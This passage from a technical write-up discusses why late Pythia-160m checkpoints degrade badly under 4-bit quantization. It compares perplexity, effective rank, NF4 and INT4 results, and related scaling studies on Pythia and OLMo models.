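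The unrounded model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6% in the original run and by the same percentage in Armstrong's results, from 33.4 to 35.3. The second contributor was therefore mistaken in thinking that this worsening conflicted with Armstrong's account, in which perplexity barely moves. The unrounded model got worse while its 4-bit version collapsed, and the two changes may have a common cause. The earlier checkpoint was better both before and after rounding, which makes it easier to choose between them.

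The thread also tests a possible warning sign, the effective rank of the updates that the layers add to the token vectors, which measures how many independent directions these updates use. It fell by about half in all three runs, even though the damage was mild in one and severe in the other two, so it doesn't predict how bad the damage will be.

NF4 reduced the damage to the final original checkpoint from 2.93 to 0.15, or from a perplexity nearly 19 times as high to one 16% higher. The increase between the two steps was within the noise for each run separately. The contributor doesn't separate the effect of the grid's shape from other differences between the two methods, such as which layers they convert. Still, the final model's weights can evidently be stored in some 4-bit form without most of the damage. Armstrong's INT4 damage at the same checkpoint was 1.82, lower than the 2.93 from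 one step size per row. This is weak evidence that his groups were 128 weights within a row, though the test texts differed.

#### Beyond Pythia-160m

Studies that fit general laws to the Pythia models left out the worst of the collapse. Ouyang and colleagues used no checkpoints after step 98,000 because they believed that the training data probably repeated after that point. For a model of this size, their formula predicts that 4-bit quantization raises the loss by 0.12 at step 98,000 and, if extended, by 0.14 at step 143,000. Armstrong reports increases of 0.39 at step 100,000 and 1.82 at step 143,000. Ouyang and colleagues used GPTQ, which explains part of the gap, but a formula in which the increase grows with the square root of the data cannot produce a nearly fivefold rise in the last 43,000 steps. Repeated data is not an obvious cause of the collapse, which began well before step 98,000.

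Late deterioration may be partly peculiar to the small Pythia models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared Pythia-14M with an OLMo model of the same size trained under the same conditions. Pythia's loss worsened towards the end of training as the effective rank of its weights dropped sharply, whereas the OLMo model showed neither change. An OLMo model trained with less data and smaller batches reached a low effective rank without losing quality, so a drop in rank alone is not enough to cause the deterioration. The study did not involve quantization.

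Armstrong lists the single model size and single training corpus as limitations. The much larger SmolLM3 and OLMo2 models also became harder to quantize as their learning rates fell. But their unrounded loss was still improving, so they did not go through the phase in which Pythia-160m's 4-bit accuracy collapsed.
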